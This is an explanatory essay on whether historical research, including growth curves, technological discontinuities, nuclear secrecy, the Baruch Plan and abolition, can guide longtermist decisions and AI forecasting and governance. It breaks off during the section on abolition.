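# Studying large historical trends, progress and collapse as a longtermist career

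## What 80,000 Hours suggested in 2020, and how readers answered

In 2020 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours suggested that some people who want to improve the long-term future should consider becoming historians of large societal trends, turning points, progress or collapse. Such a historian might ask what set off the Industrial Revolution, how campaigners ended slavery, or how societies recover from collapse. The hope was that the answers would help people judge which large changes to expect and which to work for.

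80,000 Hours researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defined longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Introduction to longtermism* derives this view from the ideas that future people matter, that there could be a vast number of them, and that what people do now may predictably affect their lives. History is relevant to the third idea because the past holds the only finished examples of people changing, or failing to change, what came after them.

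80,000 Hours called its top recommendations priority paths. *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* names ten, including AI policy, AI safety research, work on biological risks and grantmaking, but not the historian path. That path appeared on a second, looser list that Arden Koehler posted for 80,000 Hours on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 June 2020. Koehler (2020) then posted the list on the organisation's blog on 3 August as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*. In a companion post on problem areas, 80,000 Hours explained that it wanted to look beyond its top priorities because people differ in talent and temperament, and because each extra person who joins the same few causes eventually adds less.

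### The entry and its argument

To draw up the list, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers, including members of its own staff, which careers they thought people undervalued. It asked for paths that might shape the long-term future and that the priority paths did not already cover. If a path came up twice, the team presumed that it belonged on the list, then spent a little time looking into it. This was a light filter, so a place on the list meant only that a few well-informed people had the same hunch. The forum post asked readers which of the ideas were less promising than they looked.

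The historian entry comes first on the list in 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* and is only a few paragraphs long. 80,000 Hours argues that if researchers better understood long trends (in the economy, ideas, morals and wellbeing) and inflection points, the periods when a long trend changes direction or speed, they might see what could cause other important shifts later on. It concedes that scholars have written a good deal about these subjects, but says they have seldom done so quantitatively or to help anyone make decisions. As evidence, it points out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had to commission its own histories of philanthropy because it found so little that met its needs. This example is the entry's only concrete sign of demand, and it covers just one funder and one subject.

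80,000 Hours also warned that the path is highly competitive and cannot absorb many people. Most who take it would need an academic post, and universities have too few of those. A humanities doctorate leaves people with few other career options, so it considered doing historical research as an economist less risky. 80,000 Hours had not studied the prospects of history academics in particular and referred readers to its discussion of philosophy instead.

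The entry goes from claiming that this research is useful to giving career advice without explaining how knowing the causes of the Industrial Revolution would change what a funder or an official does. It also doesn't mention AI, although the same list includes AI hardware and jobs at AI labs. The connection to AI appears in related material. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* gives historians five sample questions, two of which are obviously useful for thinking about AI: how often technologies have caused sudden jumps in progress, and what has drawn companies and countries into arms races. The other three concern lasting changes in values, the record of people who tried to solve problems thirty or more years ahead, and successes and failures in regulating technology. Effective Thesis' *History*, a guide for students choosing a dissertation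 topic, proposes that historians look for "partial analogies" for AI and bioengineering.

According to its archive, 80,000 Hours turned the entry into a separate career review in October 2021. *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse* keeps most of the earlier wording, but now rates the path "Sometimes recommended" and states that the review is based on a shallow investigation. It also says more about working outside universities, whether independently, at a foundation or in an effective altruism research group. 80,000 Hours warns that these positions will be hard to get because they require strong research skills, a good knowledge of effective altruism and an unusual way of thinking. By September 2025, it had placed the review in an alphabetical list of further careers and cautioned that some of the list's advice was a little out of date.

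A neighbouring path, macrostrategy research, has had much closer attention. It is research on which large problems and opportunities humanity faces and which to put first. Qureshi (2026) announced 80,000 Hours' review of this path, *Macrostrategy research*, in *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity's future*. The review is based on an in-depth investigation.

### What readers wanted historians to study

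Michael Aird, who was about six months into a career in longtermist research and had no background in academic history, replied to the forum post with a list of topics. Koehler asked for a fuller version that 80,000 Hours could link to. In *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, Aird (2020) listed ten topics and, for most of them, the decisions that the research could inform.

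| Topic | What it could help people decide |
|---|---|
| Growth and progress of every kind, from economic to moral | Which developments to expect, whether anyone can speed or redirect them, and how lasting the damage from a catastrophe would be |
| The collapse of societies and their recovery | How much effort to put into preventing collapse, and what would make recovery more likely |
| The rise and fall of social and intellectual movements | How much to invest in building effective altruism, and whether to favour projects that would outlast it |
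| Efforts to regulate or redirect technology | How to govern a new technology |
| The spread of nuclear and other weapons, and efforts to stop it | How to keep a dangerous technology from spreading |
| Past predictions, especially of extinction or the end of the world | How far to trust long-range forecasts and estimates of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects |
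| The widening of moral concern to new groups | How to extend it to animals, future people or digital minds, and whether to put survival or a better future first |
| Legal and political efforts on behalf of neglected groups | Whether to back more such efforts, and how to design them |
| How long Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and similar regimes could have lasted in other circumstances | How seriously to take the risk of lasting totalitarian rule, and how to lower it |
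| Harm from people with traits such as sadism or psychopathy | Which institutions keep such people in check |

Aird did not say which decisions research on technology regulation and weapons proliferation could inform, but they are easy to infer, since both topics offer precedents for controls on AI. Research on the history of predictions could tally which past warnings came true, which would help readers judge how much weight to give forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The question about regimes may have a different answer in a world with advanced AI. In the political science section of its research list, 80,000 Hours asks whether AI-powered surveillance, persuasion and robotics will make totalitarian systems more resilient. If so, the forces that brought down the Soviet Union might not be enough to bring down a later totalitarian state.

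Jamie Harris of Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how humanity widens its moral concern, replied to Aird with nine topics, some of which overlapped with the first list. Harris and colleagues had already started on several. They had written historical case studies, which are close studies of one past episode meant to inform a present decision. These covered the British antislavery movement and American campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. The case studies were meant to help campaigners against animal farming, so the institute looked for fairly recent movements in which allies did most of the campaigning, as they must for animals. The institute also studied nuclear power, genetically modified food and biofuels to learn how cultured meat might win acceptance.

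A more ambitious proposal was to collect many historical turning points and work out how much each resulted from deliberate effort, from slow forces that hardly anyone could influence, or from luck and other people's snap decisions. Harris had made a rough attempt in 2019. The question concerns contingency, the degree to which an outcome depended on particular people and events and could have gone otherwise. It matters to longtermists because, if thoughtful people have seldom managed to steer events, there is less reason to expect them to do so now.

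Harris presented that early attempt at a workshop of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. MacAskill suggested looking only at people who knew what they wanted to change and checking whether they succeeded, since it is hard to say what a well-meaning person ought to have wanted from the French Revolution. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thought people could do more to shape the aftermath of a world war than to cause or prevent one.

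The rest of Harris's list is more varied and includes how academic fields grow, why some churches, banks and armies last for centuries, why cooperation breaks down, and when formal research has influenced critical decisions. A good study of that last topic would test the premise of the historian path. Harris thought any of the topics could take a month at low rigour or several lifetimes.

### Who should do the work, and what to expect from it

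The case for training as a historian starts with how effective altruists had been using history. Aird described a pattern in which people without historical training wrote brief analyses, others found them interesting and perhaps made big decisions based on them, and nobody followed up with more rigorous work. If that is right, some of the movement's choices rest on amateur history that no specialist has checked. Westenberg, writing from outside the movement, complains more harshly in *Why Are All the Smart People So Bad at History?* that its members are too certain about the past and treat it as a set of levers to pull. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, the intellectual historian Tom Moynihan favoured some effective altruists becoming historians, though he called it a risky choice.

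The forum commenter Oscar Buck, replying to Rose Hadshar's *What pieces of ~historical research have been action-guiding for you, or for EA?* (2022), explained what training in history adds. Historians usually cannot gather more information from the people they study, so they have to work out what evidence survives and what it can reliably show. Economists who want figures for the Roman economy depend on someone who knows Roman society well enough to tell which partial or politically slanted sources to believe. Without that help, they might sift through bad data or give up. Historians can also warn when two events, such as the Haitian and French Revolutions, are too entangled to study separately. Hadshar, who had studied history, liked this account but doubted that it described the typical historian. She recalled that much of the discipline consists of very close work on sources with little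 synthesis, and she thought some of this work came from pressure to specialise and had little value.

Others thought that people who weren't historians could do the same research. In the first comment on the 80,000 Hours post, the user zdgroff recommended a doctorate in economics, specialising in economic history. Economic historians study everything from religion to gender roles, work in archives when they need to, and attempt ambitious, if controversial, statistical analyses of long-term trends. They also have better career prospects outside academia. Political science might be suitable too. The commenter pointed out that anthropologists had written two of the five works the entry cited as examples of history. Koehler promised to revise the text, which now credits "historians and other academics".

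Aird agreed and added that the researcher need not be an academic. Aird cited a study of sudden technological advances by the research group AI Impacts, which looked thorough to Aird although no historians wrote it. Harris, who has a history degree, guessed that social scientists would usually do this work better.

The best reason for thinking so is that a lesson from the past is only as good as the judgement about what caused the outcome. Effective Thesis quotes a criticism from Sentience Institute that historians often favour narrative and intuition over explicitly weighing the evidence. The guide recommends comparing many events to see whether an apparent lesson holds across them, which is closer to how social scientists work. It still allows for single case studies, partly because a dissertation has room for little else and partly because people who make the comparisons need good studies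 to compare.

Buck expected less from history than either camp did. Hadshar had asked for examples of historical research that had directly changed what somebody did, and the few replies included no clear example. Jaime Sevilla, who listed several histories of social movements, was unsure how far they had guided anyone. Buck would be "kind of shocked" if history in the strict sense directly changed what anyone did, but expected it to provide material for other researchers, such as a catalogue of near-collapses, an overview of social movements, or a clearer account of how technology changed women's work.

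Harris's experience fits this view. When Aird suggested that people who had written case studies might be most useful as resident experts, Harris could remember being consulted only twice. Harris also found that a case study tends to give weak evidence on many questions at once, so people who do not read it miss most of its value. One short forum thread and one researcher's memory do not prove much, but these people wanted history to be useful and had looked for signs that it was.

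Part of the disagreement is about what counts as history. Buck would class a study of what causes civilisations to collapse as anthropology, and a study of how colonial mining affected later poverty as economics. Koehler, whose entry includes a historian of collapse, and zdgroff both count such work as historical research. Buck could therefore accept that such work guides decisions while still denying that history does.

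Other differences depend on facts. If long records of growth and invention improve forecasts about AI, then research on the past can guide action, and people with quantitative training could do much of it. If the useful lessons come from particular episodes, they also need to apply to different times and technologies. *Some research ideas on the history of social movements*, a later list of questions, is mostly pessimistic about studying anything before the modern period because too much has changed since. Someone choosing a career also needs to know whether the work requires a historian and whether anyone will pay for it.

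## Whether records of growth and invention inform AI forecasts

### A curve through twelve thousand years

In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy studied whether the pattern of past economic growth could help the funder think about the future, including the effects of AI. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. It ends at $73.6 trillion. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimating earlier output mostly means estimating population.

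The economy has taken less and less time to double. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, while the earliest ones probably took millennia. Roodman described this with the equation g = s × y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. B sets how much growth speeds up as the economy grows, and Roodman estimated it at about 0.55.

| Value of B | Growth rate after output rises tenfold | Time from 3% growth to infinite output |
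|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same (exponential growth) | Never |
| 0.55 | About 3.5 times as high | About 61 years |
| 1 | Ten times as high | About 33 years |

Any B above 0 gives superexponential growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as output (y) gets larger. The equation then makes output infinite at a definite date, because 1/y^B falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3%, that takes about 61 years.

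Roodman's full model gives an earlier date, 2047, give or take 16 years. For the simple equation to give the same date, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5%, so the fitted curve was already well ahead of the real economy.

The full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. In one run, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman ran the model 10,000 times, and the real series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The model therefore misses both the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth of recent decades.

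The curve has some basis in economic theory. In economist Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed, unexplained rate, which keeps growth steady. If people can invest in technology as they do in factories, growth leads to faster growth. Roodman gives the example of an economy in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each yields twice as much. With four times as much to invest, each input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36.

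Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the economy is unstable and could surge or plunge, not as a literal forecast. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a surge. The equation assumes that new ideas spread instantly, and it leaves out energy and natural resources. When he added resources that the economy uses up, output crashed instead of exploding. A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

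### Doubts about the curve

Ben Garfinkel, who had researched premodern growth as a hobby, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that there may have been no long acceleration in growth. Most premodern figures are extremely unreliable. For example, the economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 paper used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thought a single rise in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. When he estimated B from population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth.

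Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. Roodman is right mathematically, because any positive B eventually leads to infinity. But Garfinkel's range includes 0 as well as many positive values, and the figures behind it are poor, so the data before 1700 can't settle even whether B exceeds 0.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to work with unreliable data by comparing very long periods. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much to be plausible, even with data this uncertain, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization. But Christiano conceded that the estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If output only doubled between then and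 1500, the same calculation implies a plausible hundredfold rise over the earlier period, and the evidence for early acceleration disappears.

Garfinkel concluded that there was less reason to expect a future explosion than people had supposed. Others thought an explosion would be about as likely even if growth had come in separate episodes. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of phases, each with a steady growth rate much higher than the last. He calculated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the economy might end up doubling every two weeks or less. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy uses this result in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, to argue that a growth explosion this century would still be plausible if Roodman's curve were wrong. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason to expect the phases to follow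 a pattern. Hanson's projection extends a trend from very few transitions, so the two-week figure deserves little weight.

Christiano's conclusion from the record was "maybe, maybe not". He thought this was still enough to reject the common assumption that the future will be like the recent past, and that the next step was to look at the technology itself. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

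The slowdown is also a reason to study AI itself. In the usual explanation of accelerating growth, more ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas. In most of the world, people now have fewer children as they get richer, so more output no longer leads to more people. AI could restore the feedback by doing the work that extra people used to do, and Karnofsky points out that most growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over all research and production. The forecast then depends on whether and when AI can do this, and better estimates of the Roman economy would not help answer that question.

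### What historians add

Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford University, found a similar pattern using a different method. For the book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, he scored the development of Eastern and Western societies since the last ice age, using measures such as energy use and the size of the largest city. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the score had risen by about 900 points over that period and would reach about 5,000 within another century if recent trends continued. On a linear scale, the score looks almost flat until about 1800, which Morris thinks is one reason historians often missed the longer trend. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, the score rises for thousands of years. Over still longer periods, the rate of increase also rises.

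Morris extrapolates that Eastern development will catch up with Western development in 2103, though he did not claim that the date was precise. His discussion of how growth changes the way people live is more useful. If the world economy kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would be about 30 times larger in a century. A hunter-gatherer could have understood a thirtyfold increase, but not that it would mean permanent villages, new diseases, days spent ploughing, and eventually kings. Morris therefore dismisses the idea that the economy could grow this much while life stayed roughly the same with better gadgets. He also warns that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries.

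Many of Morris's colleagues think this sort of work is not quite serious, because there is no evidence about events that have not happened yet. Morris concedes that historians have a terrible record of predicting such events, but he answers that people should find ways to test projections against each other.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how sustained growth became possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes his explanation in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Between 1300 and 1700, incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew, despite important inventions such as the printing press. People had instructions that worked, which Mokyr calls prescriptive knowledge. But they seldom had propositional knowledge, an understanding of why the instructions worked, so one invention rarely led to the next.

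During the Scientific Revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries, precise measurement and controlled experiments began to connect science and technology. Knowledge of air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and steelmaking advanced once people understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Britain also had many skilled artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products people would buy. Groups that stood to lose from new technology had less power to block it in Britain's Parliament, where they could bargain instead.

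Forecasters can look for these conditions, which a fitted curve does not show. The academy suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge. On Mokyr's account, that would not be enough if firms could not use the results or if established interests blocked them. A forecaster who relied only on output growth would have no reason to check for either problem.

Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution differently. In Garfinkel's summary of his account, expanding trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, which made labour-saving machines profitable to build. A forecaster persuaded by Allen would watch the cost of AI relative to wages, rather than AI's contribution to science, which Mokyr's account would make the thing to watch. It is hard to know who is right because there was only one first Industrial Revolution to study.

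### How often technologies jump

Even a correct theory of growth would leave open whether AI will improve steadily or in leaps, which affects how much warning people get. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, uses the history of other technologies to study this question. It measures a discontinuity, or sudden advance, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two points a year. If it now scores 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which puts it 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

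AI Impacts carried out 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the Great Eastern, a giant steamship
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
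- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme of the modern cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. By contrast, AI Impacts found only a moderate, uncertain discontinuity from Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and none in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived.

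Some jumps came after steady progress that the records did not show. Aeroplanes got faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a two-man crew flew across about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes, rather than Atlantic crossing times, could have predicted this jump. AI could produce similar surprises if it improves gradually at each part of a job but is of little use until it can do the whole job.

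The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to predict it. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially, as AI Impacts usually assumed. The record for British warships looked more like a superexponential curve, and on that assumption the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Clear jumps of more than a century of progress appeared in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the chance that a technology picked at random will have such a jump, because it chose trends that it suspected of containing them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big.

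Sempere worked mostly from Wikipedia entries and his own judgement, and warned that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which comes to 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. AI Impacts had already examined eight of the technologies, nearly all of which Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three, which supports a discount of about the size he guessed. For AI, Sempere raised the historical estimate to 30%, based on his own views about AI rather than any formal method.

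One reader of Sempere's study doubted that smoothness on a graph was the right thing to measure, because progress in shipbuilding may have been gradual in Europe but would have seemed sudden to the Aztecs. Neither study shows how suddenly a technology affects people who have not been following it.

### AI's own record

The two AI trends in AI Impacts' study were fairly smooth. AlexNet, a 2012 program that made an important advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

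The Epoch Capabilities Index, a newer measure, covers a much wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created it by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate, a five-point gain takes about four months. AI Impacts' method would also subtract the time since the previous record, making the jump even smaller.

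The new record falls far short of a discontinuity by that standard, but the standard poorly suits a field that moves this fast. A ten-year jump would require 140 points at once, while scores rose only 52 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the current record, according to Globaia, which charts AI trends. An AI system could therefore have enormous effects without coming close to AI Impacts' threshold. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's 2025 model o3 is about three points wide, so a five-point step is not much larger than the possible error.

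The index is better at showing changes in the speed of progress. Epoch AI estimated that progress nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Progress on a separate measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Extending the older trend on Epoch AI's index would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

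Sharp changes in the pace of progress are common in the history of technology. AI Impacts found them in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change came with a discontinuity. Grace cautions that this was a quick observation and needs checking. AI's recent acceleration came without a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so a forecaster waiting for such a jump would have missed the acceleration.

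A higher score also doesn't measure how much useful work a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The growth models predict an explosion only if machines take over research and production, so the share of that work AI does is a better guide to whether one is coming than its benchmark scores.

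## Whether lessons from the atomic bomb, abolition and collapse transfer

### Secrecy and the atomic bomb

Researchers have studied particular historical episodes to work out what to do when a dangerous technology is coming, because growth curves and benchmark scores are little help with that decision. For AI, they have turned most often to the atomic bomb.

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb. Admirers cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time to reduce the risk. Katja Grace checked this story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She found that Szilárd predicted well but that his efforts to reduce the risk had limited or unclear effects.

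According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, Szilárd secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. He later persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results. This secrecy largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that fission releases, and several countries then began weapons programmes. Grace thought Szilárd probably slowed the German project, though perhaps to little effect, since it fell far behind for other reasons. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. His government set up a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the huge later expansion of the American programme.

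An episode recounted in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) shows how hard it is to judge how much secrecy helped. Szilárd stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing evidence that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, never found their mistake, and had to rely on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy may have helped keep them from finding it, but Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. Secrecy also alerted the Soviets, who noticed that same year that prominent physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

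Soviet spies did much better than the censors. In September 1941 they obtained a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb, around the time American scientists saw the work. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. By one Soviet estimate, they collected 10,000 typed pages in total, and historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

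Ord uses this record to argue against building more powerful AI systems first and working on safety just before they reach general intelligence. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the American bomb, he expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leading team would have almost no time to stop and make its system safe. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of AI research.

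Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they could recruit from communist circles in the West. He guesses that people who believe in open technology might leak AI secrets for similar reasons. Catching up also takes more than a rival's ideas. The Soviets had detailed designs by late 1945 but didn't test their first bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans, because they still had to find uranium and build the plants. An AI company that stole an idea would likewise need enough computing power to use it, so the leader might have longer than Ord's figures suggest. But a thief who copied a finished AI model would not have to build it again. The history of the bomb is a good reason to start safety work early, but it can't reliably show how long a lead in AI would last.

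### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the proposal to a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. The group thought inspections alone would fail. It wanted a United Nations authority to own all the uranium and other bomb materials, mine and refine them, and run every activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among countries so none would gain too much if the arrangement broke down. Countries could still have nuclear power stations and do peaceful research.

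Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made its terms tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and no Security Council vetoes on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about the state of their research and the size of their uranium supply, and that the United States was asking for both before deciding whether to go ahead.

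The Soviets replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to strike Soviet facilities. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran.

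It is still remarkable that such a plan became official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that people had just lived through a catastrophic war, feared that the next one would be atomic, and were already founding new international institutions. Scientists who had worked on the bomb also campaigned for international control. But the same fears made violent solutions respectable. American generals and newspaper columnists called for a preventive war, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten one. If an AI crisis made a treaty more likely, it would probably help the advocates of force too.

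Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to events, rather than treating the final result as the lesson. Other writers have drawn at least three conclusions from the plan's failure, and knowing why it failed is not enough to choose between them. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that rivals will reject any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei suggests that limited, targeted controls may be more feasible than a monopoly, and points to the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that followed in 1957. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) still include an international monopoly among three options for AI and think it is too soon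 to tell which is most feasible.

### Whether AI is similar enough

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for studies in English, then followed up their references. She included only works that drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, and she sorted them by the problem they addressed.

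| Problem area | Example of what researchers take from nuclear history |
|---|---|
| Early development and control of a powerful technology | The record of wartime secrecy and the Baruch Plan |
| International security | Deterrence, with rival countries able to sabotage one another's AI projects |
| International institutions and agreements | An agency like the IAEA, or controls on AI chips like those on bomb materials |
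| Safety regulation within a country | A duty on developers to show that risks are below a set limit |

The usual objection is that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the lessons to transfer. Nuclear weapons are one class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium and reactors, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Governments controlled early nuclear research, whereas private companies lead in AI. No AI event has made the danger plain to everyone, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

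Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivals might behave, or serve as a warning, as the Baruch Plan does. It can also make bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered equally bold ones. On this view, even a mismatch is informative. If the IAEA's methods would not work on software, negotiators can look for something inspectors could count, such as chips.

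This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't establish that the lessons are right. Hatz's selection rules favoured authors who had found the comparison useful enough to base recommendations on it. Her review therefore shows how researchers use the analogy, but not how often it misleads them. Warnings also require more similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than she allows. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI treaties only if governments would object to them for the same reasons they objected to the plan. And in the IAEA example, it is knowledge of software that reveals the problem.

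Her reply is weakest on the choice of precedent. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computers. The nuclear comparison leads him to recommend strict safety controls, and the industrial one to recommend retraining workers and encouraging competition. From computing he expects that a few companies will dominate production while use spreads widely. Makrehchi reasonably thinks all three comparisons are partly right, but a government with limited time and money would still have to decide, from evidence about AI, which matters most. Even within nuclear history, the choice of example can shift the main worry from failing to cooperate, as with the Baruch Plan, to racing an opponent who is making little progress, as with the German project.

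A lesson transfers better when the researcher can identify what caused the outcome and check for that cause in the new case. In a 2024 study included in Hatz's review, Ding compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because helping meant revealing sensitive information. Negotiators can ask whether sharing a given AI safety method would also reveal sensitive information, without first settling whether AI is like a bomb.

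### Abolition and the shaping of values

Longtermists use the history of slavery to ask whether deliberate effort can change a society's values for centuries. Much of their evidence comes from Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire at Columbia University. In *Moral Capital*, he presents British abolitionism as partly a search for moral worth after Britain's defeat in the American Revolution.

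Brown starts from the gap between believing that something is wrong and acting on that belief. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares earlier attitudes to slavery with present attitudes to meat, which many people eat knowing that the animals suffer. During the quarrel over American independence, each side blamed the other for slavery, which turned private unease into a political issue. Quakers, who had come to believe that slaveholding violated their principles, did much of the organising. Campaigners founded a national society in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. After 1815 Britain was powerful enough to press other countries to follow. Brown doubts that those countries would have abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, and thinks it could have lasted well into the 20th century.

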